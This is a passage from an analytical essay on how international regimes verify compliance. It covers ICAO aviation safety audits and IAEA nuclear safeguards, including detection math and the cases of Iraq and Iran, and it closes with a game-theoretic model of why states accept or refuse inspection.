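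This arrangement depends on governments knowing how their own rules differ from ICAO's standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60 percent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. If one of the remaining states reports no differences, it could be complying, or it could simply not have checked. A third of member states also struggled to establish procedures for updating their aviation laws and regulations on time. ICAO attributes this partly to a shortage of qualified staff, which fits the management school's view that many violations are unintentional.

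### Why some standards need no policing

Much of ICAO's rulebook deals with matters such as radio procedures and runway markings, where each state gains by doing what the others do. Suppose a state gains 10 from using the same radio procedures as its neighbours and nothing from using incompatible ones, but would save 2 by using its own preferred system. If it left the common standard, it would gain 2 and lose 10, so the temptation to cheat, T, in the condition from Downs and colleagues' tariff model is −8. The state therefore complies without any threat of punishment. It also has no reason to hide what it does, because a radio procedure is useless if other countries' pilots do not know it.

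Safety oversight is different because a government can save money by neglecting it while still benefiting from the care that others take. Suppose five states have airlines that fly to one another's cities, and each state can pay 3 for a good inspectorate, which gives each of the five a benefit of 1. If all five pay, each ends up with 5 − 3 = 2. If one stops paying, it gets 4 and the others get 1 each. If all stop, each gets 0. A state that stops while the others pay therefore gains 2 in the first period. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, it would lose only 1.9 from one later period without cooperation. To deter it, the others would have to notice that it had stopped and withhold cooperation for at least two periods.

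These invented numbers may exaggerate the problem. A state's own citizens fly on its airlines, and if good oversight were worth more than 3 to the state, it would pay for it without outside pressure. Airlines also have reason to avoid crashes, because they lose customers as well as aircraft. Governments are probably most tempted to neglect oversight when they have little money and few of their voters fly.

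Coordination also has limits. States can have reason to choose the same rule and still disagree about which one, and a state that has invested in one system may not want to pay for a change. Most countries assign altitudes in feet, for example, while China uses metres without breaking any rules, so crews have to convert when they cross the border.

### What the auditors ask

ICAO began its safety audits in 1999. The auditors examine the government authority responsible for aviation and do not inspect airlines or airports. They work through a standard list of questions covering the whole system, from aviation law and pilot licensing to airworthiness and accident investigation. According to ICAO, the list grew from 790 questions in the 2020 edition to 851 in the 2024 edition. If a state cannot show enough evidence that it complies, the auditors record a finding and mark that question "not satisfactory".

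The result is the state's effective-implementation score, EI:

$$EI = \frac{\text{satisfactory questions}}{\text{applicable questions}} \times 100$$

Suppose 90 of 790 questions do not apply because the state designs and builds no aircraft. If its answers to 490 of the remaining 700 are satisfactory, its score is 70 percent. Every question counts equally, so a missing document can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO therefore also calculates separate scores for the questions that matter most to operational safety and for those about putting rules into practice.

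Global averages for the eight elements of an oversight system, among 159 states, were:

| Element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Government bodies and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
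| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States do better at passing aviation laws than at fixing the problems their inspectors find, and the gap has widened. The game theory would predict this, because a government can copy another country's regulations cheaply but must pay inspectors every year. The theory does not, however, distinguish governments that are unwilling to pay from those that are too poor to. ICAO's Western and Central African region scores 82.6 on aviation law, close to the European and North Atlantic region's 84.5, but on resolving safety problems it scores 35.7 against 70.5.

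The worldwide average score reached 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO. In 2014, the average for the 159 states in the table was 62.5 percent. Scores still vary widely between states. At the end of 2024, 133 of the 187 audited states scored 60 percent or more (ICAO, 2025), leaving 54 below that level. Six member states, including Somalia and Yemen, had never had an audit.

### Publication and safety concerns

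ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, lets anyone compare states' scores by technical area. States accepted this openness gradually. By mid-2008, AeroSafety World (2008) reported, all members had agreed to let ICAO publish their audit results, but the published information could be as little as a one-page chart.

A published score may also be old. The United Arab Emirates had a score of 98.86 percent in February 2015, according to Al Defaiya's *UAE Ranks Highest Worldwide for Aviation Safety Standards* (2015), and its regulator was still citing that figure in September 2025 (GulfBase, 2025). ICAO carried out 15 safety audits in 2025. At that rate, it would need almost 13 years to audit all 193 members, though it updates some scores between audits through shorter missions and document reviews. Governments also asked to postpone audits, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's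 newsletter, reports seven postponements in 2025. In the same issue, Serkan Simitcioglu, who now leads ICAO's monitoring work, says there is a clear need to consider time limits on old results, but ICAO has not decided whether to introduce them.

ICAO raises a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline, airport or other approved operator continue without meeting minimum standards, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. A low audit score alone is not enough. According to ICAO, the state and every other member receive the full technical findings. The state must report regularly on its progress, and other governments decide for themselves whether to restrict its airlines.

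At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns, one dating from 2018, remained unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO identified only one new concern in 2025, but it carried out only 15 audits that year, so the low number is little evidence about the states it did not visit.

### How poor oversight costs a country its routes

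The Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences, but only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that doubts another state's oversight therefore has legal grounds to refuse that state's airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign governments Category 1 if their oversight meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing services to the United States but cannot expand them. Airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start service or begin selling seats jointly with American carriers. A downgrade therefore does an established airline little harm at first, but more as its competitors grow. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh among the Category 2 countries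 in April 2025.

The European Union can ban a single airline or every airline that a country has certified. The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* explains that the Commission decides on advice from a committee of national safety experts, which normally meets two or three times a year. After the June 2026 update, 154 airlines were banned, 126 of them because of inadequate oversight in 16 countries, according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), a reprint of the Commission's announcement. The announcement also cites a survey in which only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. A banned airline may therefore lose European customers who know about the ban, even on routes outside Europe, but only half of those surveyed had heard of the list.

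Thailand shows how the audits and the penalties can work together. After an audit in January 2015, ICAO publicly flagged the country, which had a score of 33.53 percent. The FAA then downgraded it, which limited Thai airlines' services to the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017). Thailand created a new aviation authority and brought in the technical cooperation arm of the British regulator. ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017 because Thailand had dealt with the urgent problems, although its score was still only 41.11 percent. Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025) reports a preliminary score of 87.71 percent from a full audit in 2025. The FAA restored Thailand to Category 1 in April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO lifted its flag.

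Thailand lost routes, which fits the enforcement school's explanation, and had British advisers at the same time, which fits the management school's. Its tourist industry also depends on air travel, so the case cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

Kyrgyzstan responded much more slowly. The European Commission removed Kyrgyz airlines from the list only in 2026, citing progress over the past 20 years (*Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). A ban can protect European passengers even if it does little to speed up reform at home. The threat of a ban also works only on governments that want the routes. When ICAO raised its concern about Russia in 2022, the European Union and the United States had little access left to withdraw because they had already closed their airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine.

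### Have audits and restrictions made flying safer?

The accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025), before falling to 2.2 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. With numbers this small, year-to-year changes are weak evidence of how well oversight works. If the underlying average were seven fatal accidents a year, chance alone would often produce a year with ten and another with four.

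To support its claim that the audits helped, ICAO takes the lowest fatal accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999, applies it to the growing number of flights since then, and compares the result with the actual number of accidents. The actual number fell while the projected number rose. In the terms of the Oslo-Potsdam formula, the projection is a no-regime counterfactual. It is a poor one because it assumes that without audits the accident rate would never have fallen below that earlier low, even though airlines were installing better terrain warnings and collision-avoidance systems at the same time.

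This assumption greatly affects the result. Suppose there would be 60 fatal accidents a year if the accident rate had not changed, the actual number is 10, and the optimum is zero. The regime's effectiveness is then 0.83. If better aircraft and training would have reduced the number to 15 without the regime, its effectiveness is 0.33. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety efforts contributed, but its comparison cannot show how much.

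Repeat audits more directly measure what the programme is meant to change. From 2014 to 2024, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. ICAO presents the overall average gain of 4.94 points as a sign that the programme works. But from 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, a slight decline overall. ICAO also revises its questions, which can change a score when nothing in the country has changed. Thailand's score fell from 66.08 to 61.60 percent in January 2022 for this reason.

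The FAA's evidence for its own programme is weaker. Its *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites the 90 percent of rated countries in Category 1 as broad evidence that the programme is effective. That figure measures governments' oversight, not accidents, and without a comparison group it cannot show what effect the threat of a downgrade had.

Some airlines also pay for safety audits that no treaty requires, such as the one run by their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). Carriers on IATA's registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other carriers, according to InTravel Report (2026). The audit may have made them safer, but well-run airlines are also more likely to seek and pass it, so selection may again explain some of the gap. The airlines' willingness to pay for the audit does at least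 show that many see a commercial advantage in proving that they are safe.

A more convincing study would compare airlines from countries that the FAA downgraded with airlines from countries that had similar audit scores but that the FAA had no reason to rate, and count their accidents over a decade. This comparison would still be difficult, because small national fleets may go years without a serious accident whether or not anyone oversees them well. The case for audits and restrictions therefore rests mostly on improved oversight in countries such as Thailand, and on the reasonable but largely untested assumption that better oversight prevents accidents.

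### Relying on another country's approval: the 737 MAX

Regulators save much work by accepting one another's judgments. The authority in the country where a manufacturer is based examines a new aircraft design in detail, and authorities elsewhere usually accept most of its findings. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and other regulators then approved it too.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators later found that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked. Boeing admitted that two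 of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training pilots would need.

Boeing had strong reasons to avoid crashes, but it also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training because that expense would have made the aircraft harder to sell. ICAO's audits were unlikely to catch the problem because they check whether an authority has procedures for certifying aircraft and follows them, but do not re-examine the aircraft.

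If two regulators each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw and they examine the design independently, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent. If the second accepts the first's approval without its own review, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many other countries also accept it. Real reviews fall in between, because even a careful second regulator depends partly on the manufacturer's data.

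After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, other authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, a day before the United States. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator carried out its own review and test flights and did not clear it until January 2021. Few other authorities have the engineers to do the same, so most will have to keep relying on another authority's approval.

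## How nuclear inspection works and what it has achieved

IAEA inspectors go further than ICAO's auditors, because they read a state's records and then count and measure the uranium and plutonium listed in them. The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The inspectors' first task is to detect diversion, which means taking declared material out of peaceful use to make a weapon. Finding undeclared material is much harder. It is harder still to show that inspection has kept any state from building a bomb.

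### Declarations and accounts

A state under safeguards tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each facility works. Inspectors use a facility's design to decide where to take measurements, and they visit to confirm that the building matches the drawings. The original rules normally required states to submit the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a later rule, states must submit the design as soon as they decide to build. Iran stopped applying the later rule in 2021. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

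Plant operators keep accounts of their material, much as a bank keeps accounts of money. At the end of each period they take stock, and the IAEA checks whether the books balance:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore ask whether MUF is larger than measurement error could explain, and whether the missing amount would be enough for a weapon.

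For the second question they use the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent.

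Suppose a small plant can calculate its material unaccounted for (MUF) with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and inspectors investigate whenever MUF exceeds twice that, or 4 kg. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium would trigger an investigation about 98 percent of the time. In a plant with a much larger throughput, the standard deviation might be 10 kg and the threshold 20 kg, so the same theft would trigger an investigation only about 12 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show why accounting alone cannot protect a large plant that processes plutonium in bulk.

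### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors can seal a container after measuring it, and a broken seal is a sign that somebody may have opened it. Cameras record what happens in storage halls and around reactors between visits. As long as the seals and recordings are intact, the IAEA has what it calls "continuity of knowledge" and does not need to measure everything again. Some equipment sends data to the agency remotely. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) mentions routine use of this method at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

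How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of either. Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel would take 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months.

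The IAEA uses such estimates to set a timeliness goal, a target for how soon its checks should reveal that a significant quantity has gone missing. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Speed matters for the same reason as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, where slower detection increased the gains from cheating. If inspectors detect the loss only after the state has finished its weapon, other governments have far fewer ways to respond.

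During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count the items and measure some of them. A state could try to fool them by replacing fuel assemblies with dummies or by borrowing material from another site during the inspection. It could also empty some containers, leave the records unchanged and hope that nobody opens those containers. Inspectors can catch this last trick only if the containers they measure include an emptied one.

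### How many containers to check

Measuring every container would be slow and expensive, so inspectors take a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of containers to check is:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

N is the number of containers and β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, so the detection probability is 1 − β. D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern. Inspectors find D by dividing that amount by the content of one container and rounding up.

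If a store has 100 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, a state would need to empty 8 of them to obtain a significant quantity, so D is 8. If the inspectors accept a 10 percent chance of missing all eight empty containers, the number of checks is n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)), which is 25.01. The IAEA's rule rounds this up to 26. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation shows that 25 checks are enough, with a 9 percent chance of missing all eight. With 24 checks the chance is just over 10 percent.

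So checking a quarter of the store gives a 90 percent chance of catching the theft. By the same formula, a 50 percent chance would take 9 checks, and a 99 percent chance 44.

A state could instead remove only half the plutonium from each of 16 containers. A sample of 25 would then have a less than 1 percent chance of missing all 16, but the inspectors would need an instrument that can tell a half-full container from a full one. The formula assumes that measurement error is negligible. Where it is not, the IAEA divides the sample among several methods, ranging from quick and crude to slow and precise.

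### Iraq and the problem of undeclared sites

The number N in the formula comes from the state's own declaration. If a state makes 8 kg of plutonium in a secret plant and never declares it, inspectors could measure all 100 containers and find nothing missing.

Iraq showed how serious this gap was. The country was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Although Iraq obstructed them, they discovered a large undeclared weapons programme that included enrichment plants. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

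Iraq had mostly left its declared material alone while it built the secret plants. It started a crash effort to use safeguarded reactor fuel for a bomb only after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war interrupted that effort. Inspection may have protected the fuel until then by making it too risky to remove. Iraq may also have wanted more material than the fuel could provide, in which case it would have built the secret plants anyway.

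The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It requires the state to report on a wider range of nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material. The protocol applies only to states that accept it, and by the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had it in force.

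### Swipes, satellite images and the state as a whole

Environmental sampling is one of the main ways to find undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, and laboratories check the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show whether someone enriched uranium there, and to what level. Contamination could ruin the result, so inspectors work in pairs, with one taking the sample and the other assisting without touching the cloth. They also swipe their own hands and clothing before they enter.

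In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused access to two sites where inspectors might have settled the matter. The sampling had detected a problem, but it did not stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The IAEA now also assesses each state as a whole. A team of specialists maps the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain a significant quantity, such as diverting used fuel and processing it in a secret plant. They estimate how long each route would take, but do not judge whether the state intends to follow it. Routes of two years or less count as near term. The IAEA checks short routes, and those that involve the most sensitive material, more often and more intensively. Besides inspections, the team uses satellite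 images and other information it can gather from headquarters.

By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA could therefore introduce the method with few extra visits, but this does not show that it makes inspectors more likely to find a secret plant. Nobody knows how many secret plants inspectors have missed, so nobody can calculate the probability of finding one as one can for the 100 containers.

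The IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use if the state has an Additional Protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. The agency's technical staff gather and assess the evidence, and the agency reports its findings to its Board of Governors. The governments of the Board's 35 member states then vote on whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement and whether to refer the case to the Security Council.

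### The annual results

In 2024, IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states, with these results:

| Group of states | Number | The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
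| Comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Material and facilities under safeguards remained in peaceful use |
| The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

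Only about 40 percent of the 190 states received the strongest assurance. A weaker result does not mean the IAEA suspects a state of cheating. The 61 states in the second row, for instance, had accepted the Additional Protocol, but the agency had not finished checking whether they had anything undeclared.

The figures for 2025 were similar. According to an EU statement (2026), the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. It could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from checking some declared material, although they found nothing suspicious. The agency reached no conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

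### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had accumulated an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. If all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT had produced uranium enriched to this level.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, where inspectors had detected traces of uranium. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided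 to withdraw its inspectors.

Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in late August and visited undamaged facilities in Tehran in the autumn. In September the IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures for wider access, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board demanded detailed reports on its uranium. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped the visits again. Inspectors came back in June and September 2026, but Iran let them see only Bushehr. The plant's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That is far below the enrichment level that most worries other governments.

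IAEA inspectors no longer know how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is or what form it is in, and they can't tell whether enrichment has stopped. They also don't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, but in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that it had lacked continuity of knowledge of Iran's stock for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

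Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspection. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Some of these gaps existed before the attacks. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops, so even before the bombing they had no reliable count of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). They could still measure the declared uranium then, and the 440.9 kg figure that governments and journalists continue to cite comes from that work.

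Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments reply that there is now no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out, and that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance and for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three states voted in favour, three voted against and eight abstained, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). New penalties are unlikely, because China and Russia voted against the referral and can veto any action by the Council.

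The Council did impose a series of sanctions after the previous referral, in 2006. It suspended them under a nuclear deal in 2015, and they returned in 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, because the deal restored them unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The WTO's retaliation rules work similarly. Penalties can therefore be close to automatic if states agree on them in advance. But the NPT has no such mechanism, and the restored sanctions did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites.

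### Has the NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons?

The case of Iran shows what inspectors can learn and how a state can shut them out. It does not show whether more states would have nuclear weapons without the NPT. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing members with non-members, but this comparison is subject to the selection problem.

A treaty against nuclear weapons can look extremely effective without changing any state's behaviour if most of its members never wanted the weapons. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 want nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 start a weapons programme whether or not they join the treaty. Of the 80 uninterested states, 76 join, but only 4 of the 20 interested ones do. Two of the 80 members (2.5 percent) then start a programme, compared with 8 of the 20 non-members (40 percent). A researcher who compared only the interested states would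 find that the treaty had no effect, since half of them start a programme in both groups. This comparison is difficult in practice because governments seldom announce that they want a bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data from 1970 to 2000. Because a government's intentions are hidden, they used each state's public record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to take on treaty commitments. After accounting for that willingness, they found that NPT members were still less likely than other states to pursue nuclear weapons.

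This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but its strength depends on how well the record reflects a government's interest in a bomb. A government might readily join treaties on trade and pollution and still want nuclear weapons because it fears a neighbour. If such governments tend to stay out of the NPT, the estimate would overstate the treaty's effect.

*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, 2007) found that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the international system as a whole. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Mark Bell, 2016) tested many of the factors that other researchers had proposed and found that few reliably explained or predicted which states would seek nuclear weapons.

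Arguably, no statistical method can isolate the NPT's effect. Only about a dozen states have seriously pursued nuclear weapons since 1970, so reclassifying one or two of them can change a result. There are also very few non-members to compare with members. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty, and they were far from typical.

The treaty probably affects non-members too. A state outside it has less reason to build a bomb if its neighbours have given up nuclear weapons. NPT members must also require safeguards on any nuclear material they supply to a non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not that state has joined. Comparing members with non-members misses any benefit both groups share, so it could understate the treaty's effect. Selection bias pushes the estimate the other way, and nobody knows which error is larger.

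The NPT may still have an effect, but these objections mean that the statistics deserve only moderate weight. They are even weaker evidence about inspection. The studies estimate the effect of joining the treaty, which brings a legal ban, access to nuclear trade and safeguards all at once, so even a perfect estimate would not show how much of that effect came from the inspectors.

### American pressure and security guarantees

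The United States had its own reasons to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it often had the means. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible, that threat has deterred states that depend on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. Sanctions seem to fail because the states that pursue weapons despite the threat are mostly those with little to lose, and judging sanctions only by these states leaves out the ones that were deterred.

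Protecting a state may discourage it from seeking nuclear weapons, as threats can. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. But the effects of protection and pressure are hard to separate, because an ally that relies on American troops also has to worry that Washington might withdraw them if the ally seeks its own weapons.

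South Korea illustrates the problem for the statistics. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn some of its troops. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and made clear that the alliance was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and suspended the programme soon afterwards. American pressure probably explains both the ratification and the suspension, but in a dataset the case looks like a success for the treaty.

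Neither explanation covers every case. Sweden and Switzerland both considered nuclear weapons, gave up the idea and joined the NPT without a formal ally to protect them. Cost and domestic opposition mattered in Sweden, and its leaders may also have expected American help in a war. The treaty could have given such states some assurance that other European countries, especially West Germany, would stay non-nuclear too.

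American pressure also works better when somebody can find out what a state is doing. Taiwan joined the NPT but kept working towards a weapons capability. In the 1970s IAEA inspectors noticed irregularities in its handling of reactor fuel, and the United States, which supplied much of Taiwan's security and nuclear fuel, made it close a laboratory that could have separated plutonium. The work later resumed. In 1988 the United States had the research reactor shut down, and this time it relied more on evidence from a Taiwanese scientist who had been passing information to the CIA than on inspections.

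## Why states accept or refuse inspection

Nearly every state lets IAEA inspectors into its civilian nuclear plants, but governments have rarely let a rival inspect their missile factories or air bases. Some may refuse in order to hide a violation, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a government that intends to comply may refuse. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn where the country is weak and how to attack it.

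### When a deal works without inspectors

In each period of Coe and Vaynman's model, two rival states divide something they both want, such as influence over a disputed region. State B can try to build a new weapon that would let it demand a larger share. State A can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. Arming and conflict are both wasteful, so both states could do better under a deal in which B does not arm and A offers B better terms in return.

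Satellites and spies may let A watch B well enough from outside. A deal without inspectors is possible if:

$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k + \delta\lambda[W - V]$$

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. Working on the weapon for one period reduces B's payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ. W is B's expected payoff once it has the weapon, and V is its expected payoff if the deal collapses first, so W − V is B's gain from succeeding. As in the tariff model, the discount factor δ makes future gains count for less.

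The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. S is the surplus, the amount by which the deal's total value exceeds what the two states would get without it. A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying, and withdraws the reward if it learns that B has cheated. A learns this if the weapon succeeds, which has probability λ, or if A detects work that has not yet succeeded, which has probability τ in a given period.

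Suppose δ is 0.95, so all present and future periods together are worth 20. Without a deal, a conflict leaves A with 10 and B with 8 and destroys the other 2, so S = 2. With the weapon, B could expect 18, so W − V = 10. If k = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.75. The expected loss is 0.19 + 1.71τ, which equals the temptation when τ is about 0.33.

In this invented example, a 33 percent chance of detection per period is enough because B will probably need several periods to succeed. If B kept trying, it would have only about a one in four chance of finishing the weapon before A noticed. But if λ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would need an 87 percent chance of detection per period. States should therefore find it easier to limit weapons that take a long time to build.

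### How inspection can make a deal impossible

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. The trouble is that their information may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. For both states to keep the deal, its total value must be at least as large as what they could get by openly breaking it:

$$1 + \delta W_A - k + \delta[\lambda W + (1-\lambda)V] \le \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

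W_A is what A can expect if it starts a conflict while B is still open to inspection. The terms with k, W and V give what B can expect if it expels the inspectors and starts arming. The 1 is the value of the current period, and the right side is the total of 20.

Suppose inspection would shift 1 unit from B to A in a conflict, leaving A with 11 and B with 7. The left side is then 19.8, so a deal is still possible, but the chance of detection must rise to 38 percent because B now has more to gain from the weapon. If inspection shifts 2 units, the left side is 20.75 and no deal is possible, however good the inspectors are, because A would gain too much by using what they had learned.

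Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection gave away nothing of military value, rivals could always reach a deal, even without trusting each other. But their model assumes that a state acts on the violations it detects, and the slow response to Iran's breach shows that governments may not. The model also leaves out what inspection costs, which is reasonable because inspectors cost far less than an arms race.

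A neutral inspectorate could in principle tell state A only whether state B was complying, but B would have to trust that none of the inspectors worked for A.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had good reason to doubt this. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it went on obstructing the UN inspectors sent after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also guarded his life. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places.

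The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recorded meetings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

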